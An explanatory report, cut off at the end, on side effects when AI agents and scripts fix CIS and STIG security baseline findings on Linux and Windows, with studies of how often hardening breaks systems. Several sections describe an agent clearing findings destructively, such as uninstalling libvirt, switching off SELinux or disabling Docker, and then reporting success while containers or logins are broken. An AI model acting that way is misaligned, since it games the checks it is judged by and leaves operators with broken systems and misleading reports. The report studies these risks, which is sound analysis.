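# Side effects when AI agents fix system security configurations

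## Security baselines, rule checks and automated fixes

Security configuration, or hardening, means choosing a computer's settings so that attackers have fewer ways in. These settings control, for example, which services run, who can read which files, how long a password must be and what network traffic the machine forwards. Most organisations start from a security baseline, which is a published list of required settings for one kind of system, and run software that compares each machine with the list. A rule check is an automated test of one setting against one rule in the baseline. A finding is a failed rule check on a particular machine, and a remediation is a change that makes the finding disappear.

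Administrators have long made remediations by hand or with scripts that other people wrote. AI agents now do some of this work. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that runs commands or edits files through tools and acts on the results. Remediation was difficult before agents were involved, because something on the machine may need a setting that looks unsafe on a list. A remediation can satisfy its rule check and still stop a program, lock out a user or undo some other protection. A side effect is any change in a system's behaviour that the remediation caused and nobody asked for.

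### Who writes the baselines

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks. The first came out in 2000, and CIS now counts more than 100, covering operating systems, cloud services, phones, desktop software and network devices. Volunteers, vendors and CIS staff discuss and test drafts until they reach consensus. Every recommendation belongs to at least one profile. CIS describes Level 1 as a base set that an organisation can apply fairly quickly and should leave machines usable. Level 2 is for environments where security is the top priority, and CIS warns that Level 2 recommendations can harm an organisation that applies them without care. Another profile contains the recommendations specific to the STIGs, the other big family of baselines.

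STIGs (Security Technical Implementation Guides) come from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), part of the US Department of Defense, and apply to military and other federal systems. A product's vendor can draft its STIG. Under DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025), the vendor receives a template of general requirements and, for each one that an administrator can configure, writes a Check (steps for testing the setting) and a Fix (steps for correcting it). The Check should state whether running it affects the system's reliability or availability. The Fix should give exact steps that leave the system in the same state no matter how often they are repeated, but the guide's instructions for the Fix don't call for a similar statement about side effects. DISA then tests the draft on a working copy of the product to see whether the Check identifies findings correctly and the Fix brings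 the system into compliance.

Each STIG rule also has a severity category. Exploiting a CAT I weakness leads directly and immediately to a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Exploiting a CAT II weakness could lead to such a loss, and a CAT III weakness weakens other protections. The categories measure the danger of leaving a setting alone, not the danger of changing it, though the two may well go together. Ansible Lockdown, a project that publishes hardening scripts, warns in its *STIG Overview* that CAT I rules also have the largest operational impact.

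DISA updates its STIGs every quarter and has also issued out-of-cycle updates that took effect on the day of release. CIS has no official update schedule, but it promises to cover each new Windows version within 90 days.

That churn, across so many settings, is why organisations want automation. The Benchmark for Windows 10 alone has 474 recommendations, so 50 desktops need almost 24,000 checks, according to CIS's *Remediate Insecure Configurations to Improve Cybersecurity*. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that harden Linux machines, cites an estimate that keeping up with STIGs by hand takes about 16 hours per server a year. The estimate comes from SteelCloud, a vendor whose *CIS Benchmarks explained* invites readers to book a demonstration of its compliance software.

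### One rule, from text to script

STIGAView's *RHEL 9 must not enable IPv4 packet forwarding* reproduces a STIG rule for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a commercial version of Linux common on servers. The rule applies "unless the system is a router". A machine that forwards packets passes on network traffic meant for other machines, which is what routers are for. According to the STIG, routing software on any other machine may send information about the network's layout where it isn't needed. The rule's severity is CAT II, and it is still current. STIG Viewer's *V-281353* (2026) has the RHEL 10 version, from March 2026.

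The manual Check is one command that prints the current value of `net.ipv4.conf.all.forwarding`. Zero means forwarding is off. Any other value is a finding, unless someone has documented the forwarding with the system's security officer as an operational requirement. The Fix is to write the line `net.ipv4.conf.all.forwarding = 0` into a configuration file and reload the settings.

ComplianceAsCode, an open-source project, turns security rules into something a machine can run. Its developer guide, *Contributing with XCCDFs, OVALs and remediations*, distinguishes the rule, written in a checklist format called XCCDF, from its check and its remediation. The check is usually written in OVAL, a language that describes the state a system should be in. The remediation may be a shell script or a playbook for Ansible, a tool that applies the same instructions to many machines. Red Hat ships this content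 in a package called `scap-security-guide`, and the OpenSCAP scanner runs it.

The project generates checks for kernel settings, such as forwarding, from a template, which Debian's *oval.template* reproduces in full. The template can test the value in the running system and the value in the configuration files that the system loads at startup. When both tests are on, the check passes only if both values are correct. The files that administrators control must set the correct value. If they don't set a value, the scanner checks the files that came with installed software. Other rules check, for example, whether a package is present or who owns a file. In every case the scanner only collects information. Red Hat's *How does OpenSCAP assessment and remediation work* explains that the designers deliberately made scanning conservative so that an assessment changes nothing.

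The automated check differs from the STIG's manual Check in two ways. It is stricter in that a machine with forwarding currently off, but no line in any file to keep it off, passes the manual Check and can fail the automated one. The template also doesn't test whether a security officer has approved the forwarding, and it could hardly do so, since that approval is in a document somewhere else. So a machine that forwards packets for a good, documented reason complies with the STIG but still fails the scan, unless someone has removed the rule beforehand.

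Red Hat's *Scanning the system for configuration compliance* defines "pass" as the scan finding no conflict with the rule, and notes that a scan does not guarantee compliance. Some rules have no automated check and are reported as "not checked". Others are hard to check well. In Red Hat's example, a benchmark requires a line in `/etc/bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a shell, but the line may come after an exit command and never run. A pass on the forwarding rule also does not show whether the web server or the database on that machine still works.

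If a check fails, OpenSCAP can run the matching fix script. According to the *oscap user manual*, the program scans the system, marks each failed rule as a candidate for fixing, finds and runs its script, and stores the output. It then immediately repeats the check and changes the rule's result to "fixed" if the check passes or "error" if it doesn't. A script that makes the check pass but breaks something else is therefore still recorded as "fixed".

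This could happen with forwarding, and the people who maintain the rules know it. ATO Pathways' *Disable Kernel Parameter for IP Forwarding on IPv4 Interfaces* reproduces the ComplianceAsCode rule for a closely related setting, `net.ipv4.ip_forward`, with a warning that virtual machines and containers (isolated packages of software that share one host) need forwarding for their networking and would stop working without it. The warning is text for a human to read. The script's opening lines check only whether the script itself is running inside a container, not whether the machine hosts any.

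### Rules that do not fit

The publishers of baselines expect some rules to be wrong for some machines. In the impact note for its own forwarding rule, reproduced in Tenable's *3.3.1.1 Ensure net.ipv4.ip_forward is configured*, CIS warns that many systems hosted by cloud providers need forwarding, so administrators there should review the requirement before turning forwarding off. DISA's guide for vendors includes a model Check about Bluetooth that is not applicable where approved external devices need Bluetooth.

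Tailoring means adapting a baseline to a site by removing, changing or making exceptions to rules, and recording the reasons. CIS tells users to adjust a Benchmark where a setting is inappropriate and to note why they needed the exception. With OpenSCAP, an administrator runs `autotailor` to create a separate tailoring file. The file can drop a rule, add one from elsewhere in the collection, or change a value such as the minimum password length, but it cannot define a new rule. Later scans and remediations use the tailored profile and leave the published one unchanged.

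When a setting doesn't match an untailored baseline, the scan reports "fail" whether somebody neglected the setting or chose it deliberately. An administrator who has worked on the machine for years can often tell the two cases apart from memory, but a script can't, and neither can an agent whose only input is the list of findings.

### By hand, by script, by agent

To fix a setting by hand, an administrator reads the Fix, thinks about the machine and types the commands. This method leaves the most room for local knowledge, but it is also the slowest. CIS estimates that working on every device by hand takes thousands of hours.

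An organisation can read a pre-written script and try it on a spare machine before applying exactly the same script to a thousand live systems. ComplianceAsCode is one of several sources of these scripts. Ansible Lockdown publishes playbooks for both CIS Benchmarks and STIGs. Microsoft's PowerSTIG converts DISA's documents into configurations each quarter and lets an organisation hold its machines to one approved version. CIS Build Kits provide policy templates for Windows and shell scripts for Linux, and CIS asks users to run them in a test environment first.

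Scripts reviewed in advance can still be wrong. Red Hat's *SCAP Security Guide release notes* list fixes that had to be corrected and rules that reported false positives. Because a shared script has the same fault everywhere, maintainers can find and correct it once, though it can also break every machine at once. Scripts also lag behind new baselines. Ansible Lockdown's *Release Schedule* gives a target of 30 days after a new baseline for getting playbooks to subscribers, though a new benchmark often takes much longer. The public gets them about three months after subscribers do. The scripts also assume a fairly ordinary machine. Red Hat supports its remediations only on systems in their default configuration, and it offers no automated way to reverse them because nothing records where each change came from.

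An agent writes the fix on the spot. In SHIELDS, for example, a language model proposes commands, runs them on the target machine, and has OpenSCAP repeat the check. It gets up to three attempts, each with feedback from the last. An agent can therefore attempt rules for which nobody has written a script. Scripts can be missing, for instance, when a new version of a product has no STIG yet. In that case, DISA's *FAQ Topics* advises using the old checks and fixes that still work and working out new procedures for the rest. When a fix fails, OpenSCAP reports "error" and moves on, whereas an agent can read the error message, discover that another file overrides the one it edited, and change that file instead. In principle, it could also inspect the machine before acting and notice that the machine has many containers.

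An organisation that lets a model write its fixes gives up having a fix that somebody reviewed in advance and that is identical on every machine. The model may write different commands for the same finding on two servers, or on the same server on two days. Even if a person or a second model approves each plan before it runs, nobody has tried that plan on a spare machine. Retries add another risk, because a second attempt starts from a system that the first may have changed. I suspect this matters less for a one-line kernel setting than for, say, the rules on how users log in, where a fix can touch several files that depend on each other.

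### Functional and security regressions

A functional regression is a side effect in which something that worked before a change no longer works, such as containers losing their network after a remediation turns forwarding off. A security regression is a side effect in which a rule check that passed before a change fails after it.

Red Hat's bug report RHEL-1797 documents a security regression, with no AI involved, after the pre-written fix for the same forwarding rule was applied. A tester installed RHEL 8.4 with a graphical desktop and a French government baseline, found that the forwarding rule failed, and let OpenSCAP fix it. A different rule, which checks whether the machine accepts instructions from the network to reroute its traffic, then failed every time. The tester wondered whether the two rules could belong in the same profile.

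Finding security regressions and finding functional regressions require different tests. A scanner can find a security regression if someone reruns the whole baseline. OpenSCAP's remediation results are not enough, because the program builds them from the original scan and updates only the rules that had failed. A rule that passed the first time stays marked "pass" even if a fix has since broken it. A functional regression may not show up even in a full rescan, so someone has to know what the machine is for and test whether it still works for that purpose.

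## How a fix can pass its check and break the system

### What a check measures

Let s be the complete state of a machine: its settings, files, accounts and running programs. A rule check is a function c(s) that returns yes or no based on only a few parts of s. The forwarding check, for example, reads one value from the running system and a handful of configuration files, so its answer would stay the same if everything else on the machine changed.

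Suppose the machine's owners describe its purpose as a list of functional tests, t₁(s), t₂(s) and so on. Each test returns yes if the machine does one thing somebody needs, such as answering a web request or accepting the nightly backup. The results depend on how the whole machine behaves, and often on how other machines interact with it.

A remediation f changes the state from s to f(s). The scan counts it as a success if c(s) was no and c(f(s)) is yes. It causes a functional regression if, for some test t, t(s) was yes and t(f(s)) is no. The scan's condition doesn't contain t at all, so meeting it implies nothing about functional regressions. With forwarding, all four combinations can occur:

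| Machine | Forwarding | Rule check | Does the machine do its job? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web server without containers | off | pass | yes |
| Container host | off | pass | no |
| Container host | on | fail | yes |
| Container host whose application has crashed | on | fail | no |

Passing every check in a baseline doesn't show that the system still works. Three hundred passes mean that the settings those checks read have the right values, but the checks usually don't cover the organisation's own application. CIS accurately promises that applying one of its Build Kits will give a "passing" status at the next assessment, which is all an assessment can confirm.

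### Direct conflict: forwarding on a container host

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, connects them by default to a private network inside the host, called a bridge network. The host forwards packets between that network and all others, including the internet. If `net.ipv4.conf.all.forwarding` is zero, the host drops packets sent from a container to the internet.

The check passes only if the value is zero, but the containers work only if it is one, so no setting satisfies both. A more capable agent wouldn't help, because there is no correct command to find. Somebody has to approve an exception or redesign the containers' network.

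The current rule, STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must not enable Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) packet forwarding* (2026), exempts routers in its title, but a Docker host isn't quite a router. According to Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls*, when Docker turns forwarding on, it also sets the firewall to drop any forwarded packet that no rule accepts, which prevents the host from acting as a router. The host's owners must therefore rely on the rule's other exception, for documented operational requirements, which the automated check ignores.

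One administrator described this failure in *Docker daemon automatically enables IP forwarding in host OS*, a thread on Docker's user forum. A security scan flagged IP forwarding on a host, the administrator disabled it, and then nobody could reach the application in the container. Someone replied that without forwarding, containers can't send traffic out or publish ports (make a service reachable through the host's address). The thread is one user's account and gives no version numbers, but it agrees with Docker's documentation.

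The same administrator had noticed that the fix doesn't last. When Docker starts and finds forwarding off, it turns on `net.ipv4.ip_forward`, which in Linux controls the same switch as the setting named in the STIG. If an agent sets forwarding to zero, the check passes but the containers lose their network. Someone restarts Docker, and the containers work again. The next scan fails, although the configuration file still has the agent's zero. The security team sees a machine that keeps drifting out of compliance, while the application team sees an odd fault that a restart fixes. An agent that runs every night could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

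Libvirt, a toolkit for running virtual machines, is another such program. It turns forwarding on whenever it starts a virtual network that needs it. Lysonek reported in *sysctl_net_ipv4_conf_all_forwarding fails on GUI installation after STIG Ansible playbook* that, as a result, the forwarding rule still failed on a desktop installation of RHEL 8 after the ready-made STIG playbook had run.

Docker 29 introduced experimental support for nftables, a more recent Linux firewall system. With that option, Docker does not change the forwarding setting. If forwarding is off when Docker starts, Docker reports an error and, with default settings, fails to start. The same fix therefore produces a recurring finding on hosts without this option and a lasting outage on hosts with it. The setting `"ip-forward": false` makes Docker skip this check and start anyway. An agent that treats a running Docker as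 proof of success could use this setting and leave the containers unreachable.

### Hidden dependence: accounts and old clients

On a container host, an agent can at least see the containers, but other dependencies leave little or no trace in the files that a check reads.

ComplianceAsCode's *Rules in DISA STIG for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9* includes the requirement that RHEL 9 "must not permit direct logons to the root account" over SSH, the usual program for logging in to a Linux machine over a network. Root is the account with unlimited rights. The check searches a configuration file for the line `PermitRootLogin no`, and the fix is to add that line. The rule is sound because it makes people log in under their own names, so the logs show who did what, and it gives attackers no chance to guess root's password. But if a backup server logs in as root every night, the fix that satisfies the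 check also makes the next backup fail, and the administrators don't notice because they use their own accounts.

Enforcing the rule on encryption ciphers (the methods that SSH uses to scramble a connection) can cut off other machines. The rule limits the server to ciphers approved by the Department of Defense, and the check compares the server's list with the approved one. A client and server can connect only if they share a cipher, so an old network appliance that supports only a dropped cipher can no longer connect. The server's configuration doesn't show that the appliance exists, though the server's logs might if it has connected recently enough.

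Removing accounts is riskier still. The profile reproduced in ComplianceAsCode's *DISA STIG for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9* allows only authorised local accounts. The automated check compares the machine's accounts with a pattern of permitted names, which a site can customise. It flags any account that doesn't match, whether the account belongs to a former employee or to a program that collects invoices. The fix is `userdel unauthorized_user`. Someone has to replace `unauthorized_user` with the name of a real account, and the finding doesn't include what that account is for.

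### Delay: the machine that stops later

The Linux audit daemon, `auditd`, records security events such as logins. A CIS recommendation in Tenable's *5.2.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* covers what should happen when the disk space for those records runs out. To comply, an administrator sets `disk_full_action` to `halt`, which shuts the machine down, or `single`, which puts it into a maintenance mode for repairs. CIS's reason is that, in high-security settings, the risk of losing the record outweighs the benefit of keeping the machine available. A shutdown is intended behavior if the site chose that trade-off, but a side effect if an agent chose it while working through a list of findings.

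The corresponding STIG rule is more permissive. STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces the version for AlmaLinux 9, a free system compatible with RHEL, in which `SYSLOG`, `SINGLE` and `HALT` all pass. These values affect users very differently. With `SYSLOG`, the daemon only writes a warning and the machine keeps running. The sample output in the Check shows `HALT`, so an agent that copies it gets the shutdown. The notes around the rule discuss this trade-off. Tenable's *AlmaLinux OS 9 audit system must take appropriate action* reproduces guidance that systems where availability is the overriding concern should keep generating audit records if possible. ATO Pathways has a similar note for RHEL 9. `SYSLOG` would still fail the CIS recommendation, though, so an agent working from the CIS list has no compliant setting that keeps the machine running.

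Red Hat's *When audit has "admin_space_left_action = halt", the system is halted* is a bug report about a related setting, which takes effect when space is low but not yet exhausted. According to the report, CIS Level 2 requires `halt` here too. The reporter, Renaud Métrich, gave the audit log its own 1 GB partition, filled 970 MB of it with random data and rebooted. Every time the machine started, it powered down within four seconds. The console showed no explanation. The system journal contained a message, but many machines don't keep that journal across a reboot, and Métrich wrote that such cases usually end up with Red Hat's support staff, who also struggle with them. He asked for a visible warning, not a change in behaviour. Red Hat's *Why the system shutdowns abruptly with security audit error?* covers the same symptoms on RHEL 6 to 10. Neither document gives the number of affected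 customers, but a support article covering five major versions suggests that the problem isn't rare.

A functional test on the day of the fix would find nothing wrong, because the disk isn't full yet.

Changes to SSH settings can also take effect late. Many of the SSH checks search a configuration file for a line of text, but the SSH server reads that file only when it starts or reloads. If an agent edits the file without reloading the server, the check passes but logins work as before. The new restriction takes effect at the next restart, perhaps months later during an unrelated update, and whoever is on duty will probably blame the update for any login problems.

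### Interaction: two harmless fixes

Suppose a machine's administrators can log in over SSH in two ways, as root or as an ordinary account called `ops` that can run commands with root's rights. The rule against root logins blocks the first, and the rule on local accounts blocks the second if `ops` is missing from the pattern of authorised names.

After the SSH fix alone, an administrator can still log in as `ops`, and after the account fix alone, as root. After both fixes, nobody can administer the machine remotely, and someone has to reach it through a physical or virtual console. The functional test requires that root or `ops` can log in, so it passes after either fix alone but fails after both. Testing each fix separately on a fresh copy of the machine would never reveal the problem.

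Métrich's test machine contains a milder interaction. Giving the audit log its own partition is sensible by itself, because a runaway log can then fill only that partition. The `halt` setting is fairly harmless by itself on a large, half-empty disk. But on a 1 GB partition, it stops the machine once the log grows to nearly 1 GB. If someone has also configured the daemon never to delete old records, the log will eventually grow that large.

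A full rescan would catch a security regression like the one in Red Hat's bug report about RHEL 8.4, but it would miss the lockout because both rules pass.

### Removing the thing that the rule is about

When a check concerns a setting that a program controls, removing the program can clear the finding. Red Hat's note on the conflict that Lysonek reported lists three workarounds: uninstalling libvirt if the site doesn't require it, changing how libvirt's virtual networks forward traffic, or tailoring the profile to leave out the rule. Any of the three can clear the finding, but uninstalling libvirt on a machine that runs virtual machines also removes the software that manages them. The scan doesn't test whether the site requires libvirt.

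Some rules stop applying when another protection is off. One rule in the ComplianceAsCode profile requires the correct SELinux label on the directory where `pam_faillock` keeps its records. SELinux is a part of Linux that restricts what each program can access, and `pam_faillock` is a module that locks accounts after repeated failed logins. The rule doesn't apply if SELinux is off or `pam_faillock` isn't in use. An agent could therefore clear the finding by turning off SELinux, which would leave the machine much less secure than the wrong label did.

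The baseline has rules that catch the removal of some components. Removing `pam_faillock` would break two other rules that require the module in the login configuration. Uninstalling the SSH server would make the rules about its settings irrelevant, but the RHEL 9 STIG also requires networked machines to have SSH installed and running. However, no published baseline has a rule that a particular organisation needs libvirt, Docker or a payroll database, so removing one of those produces no new finding. An agent can take the same shortcut in the cloud by editing an infrastructure definition (a text file from which cloud resources are created) to delete or restructure a flagged resource.

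### Why an agent may not notice

Agents often work on a remote machine through SSH, and an SSH session that is already open can survive a change that blocks every new login. The server checks its login rules only when a connection opens, and reloading it normally leaves existing sessions running. So an agent can write a faulty login rule, reload the server, read the output and run the scan without losing its connection. The check passes, but once the agent reports success and closes its session, nobody can log in.

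Opening a second connection before closing the first would catch a complete lockout, but not the failed backup or the old appliance, because the agent would connect with its own account and a modern client. Testing whether the backup server can log in requires connecting from that server, or at least using its account and ciphers.

A broken container network is easy to miss from inside the host. The host's own traffic doesn't need forwarding, so the agent can still download packages and reach other machines. Docker still correctly lists the containers as running. The failure appears only when someone tries to reach the application from outside the host or opens a connection from within a container.

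An agent could still detect these failures before changing anything. Like a careful administrator, it could list the containers, or search the login records and find that root logs in from the backup server at two every morning. But this takes extra steps that the finding doesn't prompt, and it reveals only dependencies that have left a recent trace. A client that connects once a quarter to send accounts may not appear in the logs.

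### Faults of the rule and faults of the agent

Some of these failures come from the rule itself, or from a decision to apply it without tailoring. Setting IP forwarding to zero cuts off a container host's network whether a person, a script or an agent does it. Datadog, a monitoring service, reproduces the ComplianceAsCode rule for `net.ipv4.ip_forward` in its documentation. The rule's Ansible playbook is labelled "low complexity", "medium disruption" and "reboot required". The maintainers also warn about containers and advise against including the rule in any profile for machines that need forwarding.

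Even an official fix can change settings that its rule doesn't cover. The last step of the fix at STIG Viewer is `sysctl --system`, which reloads every kernel settings file, not just the new one. If an administrator had changed another setting on the running system without updating the files, this command may quietly change it back. Any script that follows the STIG exactly has the same problem.

An agent can introduce new faults through the commands it improvises. For example, the order of lines matters in the configuration files of PAM, the Linux component that controls who may log in. According to Red Hat, OpenSCAP's scripts change PAM settings through a tool called `authselect`, which makes a backup before each change. The text of the `pam_faillock` rule shows only the lines that should be in the file. An agent that reads it and inserts the lines directly might well pass the check, but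 it would bypass the backup. An agent can also cause faults by following outdated advice. According to ComplianceAsCode, setting `ClientAliveCountMax` to zero made SSH servers before version 8.2 disconnect an unresponsive client at the time limit, but from 8.2 onwards it disables the limit. An agent that learned the old advice could disable the protection it was trying to strengthen.

Agents may also edit more than they need to. RHEL keeps its permitted ciphers in a system-wide policy that many programs share. An agent fixing a finding about SSH alone could tighten the whole policy, and older clients might then be unable to connect to a web server or a mail program either. Overriding the policy just for SSH would avoid this, but ComplianceAsCode warns that such overrides fragment the configuration and make programs behave in ways that administrators don't expect.

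Retrying a fix can make matters worse when something on the system legitimately needs the original setting. Suppose the IP forwarding finding returns because Docker has restarted. A script would set the value to zero again, which won't last but does limited harm. An agent that investigates why the finding returned may trace the change to Docker and stop or disable it. That persistence would help if a stray configuration file were overriding the fix, but it does harm when containers need the override, and the scan result is the same in both cases.

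If an agent is judged only by whether the check passes, it has no reason to prefer a careful fix to a destructive one. Removing libvirt, switching off SELinux and writing the right value all count equally as a pass. People under pressure to pass a scan can be tempted by destructive fixes too. After seeing the application become unreachable, the administrator in the *Docker daemon automatically enables IP forwarding in host OS* thread asked how to stop Docker from turning forwarding back on. But the administrator also asked whether the containers could work some other way, which someone who cared only about the scan would have no reason to ask.

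Testers can tell the two kinds of fault apart by applying the published fix to one of two identical machines, letting the agent fix the other, and running the same functional tests on both. If both machines lose the same function, the rule is probably at fault, but if only the agent's machine loses it, the agent caused the fault. The comparison can also favour the agent, since an agent that notices the containers and asks for an exception avoids a break that the published fix would have caused. An experiment that tests only the agent can't separate its faults from the rule's, so a raw count of broken machines would overstate the harm of using an agent.

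### How small risks add up

If applying each of 100 rules had an independent 0.5% chance of breaking something the machine needs, the chance of at least one break would be about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). The 0.5% is hypothetical, but studies of conventional hardening have searched directly for rules that break things.

It is also unrealistic to assume that breaks are independent. More than a dozen SSH rules in the RHEL 9 STIG configure the same server, so one malformed line can stop the server and make all of those rules useless. A machine with an unusual job, such as a container host, is likely to conflict with several network rules at once, while an ordinary one may conflict with none. If breaks cluster like this and each rule still has a 0.5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one break is lower than 39%, but the machines that do break tend to break in several places. With no assumption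 about how the rules are related, the chance could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all the breaks always happened together, to 50%, if no two ever did.

Those limits assume that the 0.5% already reflects the other fixes on the machine. An estimate made by applying one rule at a time to a clean copy would miss interactions like the one that locked out both root and `ops`. If an organisation tests each of a hundred rules separately, all 4,950 pairs of rules remain untested.

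## What studies of conventional hardening found

To judge an agent's record, we need to know how often hardening breaks things without AI. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the few figures. On a test system at Siemens, the testers had to leave out nine of the 500 rules in a CIS Benchmark, or 1.8%. The paper mentions this only in passing and doesn't specify what the system was for or what broke. At that rate, applying 100 independent rules would have an 84% chance of causing at least one break, compared with 39% at the hypothetical 0.5% per rule. One test system can't support a general estimate, but this result suggests that 0.5% isn't too high.

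Stöckle and his co-authors, of the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, mainly wanted a way to find such rules automatically. Even an administrator who knows that exactly nine of 500 rules cause the problem can't try every combination, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ of them.

### Rules as switches

For each combination of rules, the testers apply those rules, leave the other settings alone, and run functional tests. If any test fails, the combination is a breaking one. The goal is to apply as many rules as possible while every test still passes.

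Ten rules allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For 507 rules, the number of combinations has 153 digits. Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, avoids most of this work by assuming that a failure needs only a few switches in particular positions. To catch every failure that depends on two rules, the testers need a list of combinations in which each pair of rules appears in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Such a list is called a covering array. For ten rules, six tests are enough:

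| Test | Rules switched on |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Suppose rule 1 breaks the application by itself. Tests 2, 3 and 4 fail, and no other single rule or single pair would produce that pattern. Now suppose rules 1 and 6 are harmless apart but together lock everyone out. Only test 2 fails, but rules 2 and 5 or rules 3 and 4 would have given the same result, so the testers need more tests to find which pair is responsible.

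Pairwise testing can miss a break that happens only when three rules are on together. In these six tests, 30 of the 120 possible trios are never on together, including rules 1, 6 and 9.

### From ten rules to 507

Stöckle and colleagues used the CIS Benchmark for Windows 10 version 1909, which has 507 rules and therefore 128,271 pairs. Twenty tests cover all of the pairs, but covering larger groups of rules takes many more. These are the figures for the faster of the two algorithms they tried:

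| Size of group covered | Tests needed | Time to generate the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 rules | 20 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 rules | 78 | 16 seconds |
| 4 rules | 305 | 2.3 hours |
| 5 rules | 5,545 | 13.7 days |

The slower algorithm needed only 209 tests for groups of four, but it took about two days to generate them. Neither algorithm could produce a list for groups of six, the size the researchers wanted. They chose six because an earlier study of software failures had found none that depended on more than six parameters. They had no such data for security settings, so they used the same limit. In practice they recommend groups of four.

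The testers start with a virtual machine that has the organisation's software installed and check that every functional test passes. Then they apply the whole Benchmark. If the tests still pass, they can stop, because no rule breaks anything that the tests cover. Otherwise, for each combination, they reset the machine, apply the rules, run the tests and record the result. Without the reset, a change left over from one combination could make the next one fail. Undoing the rules is quicker than starting from a fresh copy, but some rules can't be undone. Siemens already had tools for running many virtual machines like this to test its own guides, as *Hardening with Scapolite* (2022) describes.

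Once the results are complete, a machine learning program builds a decision tree, which splits the combinations by whether one rule was on, then another, until each branch ends in "works" or "broken". The program then looks for the branch ending in "works" that leaves the fewest rules off. The rules left off in that branch are the ones to exclude.

### How well it worked

To measure accuracy, the researchers made up 201 sets of breaking rules and calculated which combinations each set would break, without running a machine. The method found a correct answer for 77% of the sets. They report almost 100% for the cases they consider realistic, in which no more than six rules have to combine. That figure depends on the borrowed six-rule limit, and they admit that they don't know which combinations cause trouble in practice.

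The lists covering groups of two and three did worse than expected, mostly because they contained too few tests for the decision tree to learn from. This is the problem with rules 1 and 6 on a larger scale. The method failed on one made-up set even with the longest list. That set had three separate trios of rules, and applying all the rules in any one trio would break the system, so a correct answer has to drop a rule from each. The program dropped only two rules, so the remaining trio would still have broken the system. The researchers also tried logic minimisation, an exact method that simplifies the table of results. On a smaller sample of 35 sets, it got three wrong, against four for the decision tree, and it needed more than 24 hours with the longest list.

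Their abstract mentions real problems drawn from discussions with Siemens administrators, but the evaluation describes only one test of a real function, a short script that creates a Windows user with a password and then deletes the user. The script worked on a fresh machine and failed with all 507 rules on. The researchers then ran it under the 305 combinations on two virtual machines, which took 12 hours. It failed under 156 and worked under 149. If a single rule were responsible, the split would be about even, since each rule was on in roughly half of the combinations. The decision tree identified the rule that sets the minimum password length to 14 characters; the script's password had six. The script worked again when only that rule was left out.

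The method found the right rule, but leaving it out would be a poor remedy here. The whole machine would then allow short passwords, only to save a script that someone could repair by typing eight more characters. Stöckle and colleagues mention changing the software instead, but note that this can be hard with old systems. The method can't produce that fix, because it only searches for the largest set of rules under which the tests pass.

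### No tests, no verdict

The method treats a rule as safe if it breaks only functions that the tests don't cover. The researchers wanted to use tests from industry but had to write their own, because few companies harden their systems, and those few check the results by hand. They say most organisations have no automated tests for their older systems. Even good tests on an isolated copy would miss delayed failures and lost connections from other machines.

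The researchers estimate that 30 rented virtual machines could test the 305 combinations in about two hours for around $3. This estimate doesn't include the cost of writing the tests, which is probably most of the work.

One suggestion for organisations without tests is to apply each combination of rules to the computers of selected employees and wait for complaints. These employees would have to be patient, because if a single rule breaks something they all need, about half of them will get a computer that doesn't work properly.

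### Exceptions in US government offices

In 2007 the White House's budget office ordered federal agencies to apply a common set of Windows XP and Vista settings, the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, to their desktops and laptops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published the closest thing to a field survey of the results, *Information Security* (2010). GAO reviewed 24 agencies and found that none had applied all 674 settings on every computer. Of the 23 agencies that supplied lists of the settings they had relaxed, eight had relaxed fewer than ten and three had relaxed between 76 and 130. The median agency had relaxed between 10 and 19, or 1.5% to 2.8% of the total.

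Officials told the auditors about settings that stopped custom programs from working, interfered with network printing or blocked legitimate government websites. Some settings affected others, and agencies found it hard to work out which one had caused a problem. The most common exception, made by 21 agencies, was to the rule requiring government-approved encryption algorithms. Eleven agencies relaxed the minimum password length, the same kind of rule that stopped the script in Munich.

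These lists don't give a breakage rate. Agencies also relaxed settings that conflicted with their own policies or interfered with remote support. But they would have had no reason to list breaks they hadn't noticed, and the government had already dropped 40 settings from the draft, partly because agencies had found them troublesome. The lists also weren't very accurate. At the Department of the Interior, the inspector general found 323 exceptions that nobody had properly documented and approved. Scans at two other agencies found fewer exceptions than the agencies had reported.

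The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had more than 98,000 computers and 1,900 applications. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Progress Has Been Slow in Implementing Federal Security Configurations on Employee Computers* (2009), the IRS planned to apply 254 security settings but ruled out eight of them (3.1%) because they would have harmed an application. Another 28 were still not in place, so the final number ruled out may have been higher.

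Before the rollout, IRS employees tested the applications they used in their normal work. After two weeks, the project leaders had discovered 92 applications missing from their list. On 29 October 2008 the IRS applied 102 settings. Within a few days, the system that certifies tax refunds, which nobody had tested, was having problems. The IRS has to pay significant penalties if it can't certify refunds on time, and it avoided them only because the team could reverse the settings for the employees who used that system.

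A limited search found no measured breakage rate for scripted CIS or STIG remediation. The figures from Siemens, the IRS and the median federal agency all fall between 1.5% and 3.1%, but they measure rules that organizations chose to leave out, not machines that stopped working properly. Two of the three also concern office computers running versions of Windows from the 2000s. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often running a hardening script on a Linux server today will break it. Measuring that would require running the same script on many working systems, with functional tests before and after.

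### Questions on Stack Exchange

In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) studied 316 questions about hardening on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They collected 830 posts with the tag "hardening" or with "harden" or "hardening" in the title. Then they removed posts from non-technical sites, such as one about the great outdoors, and posts more than six years old. The remaining questions date from June 2017 to June 2023.

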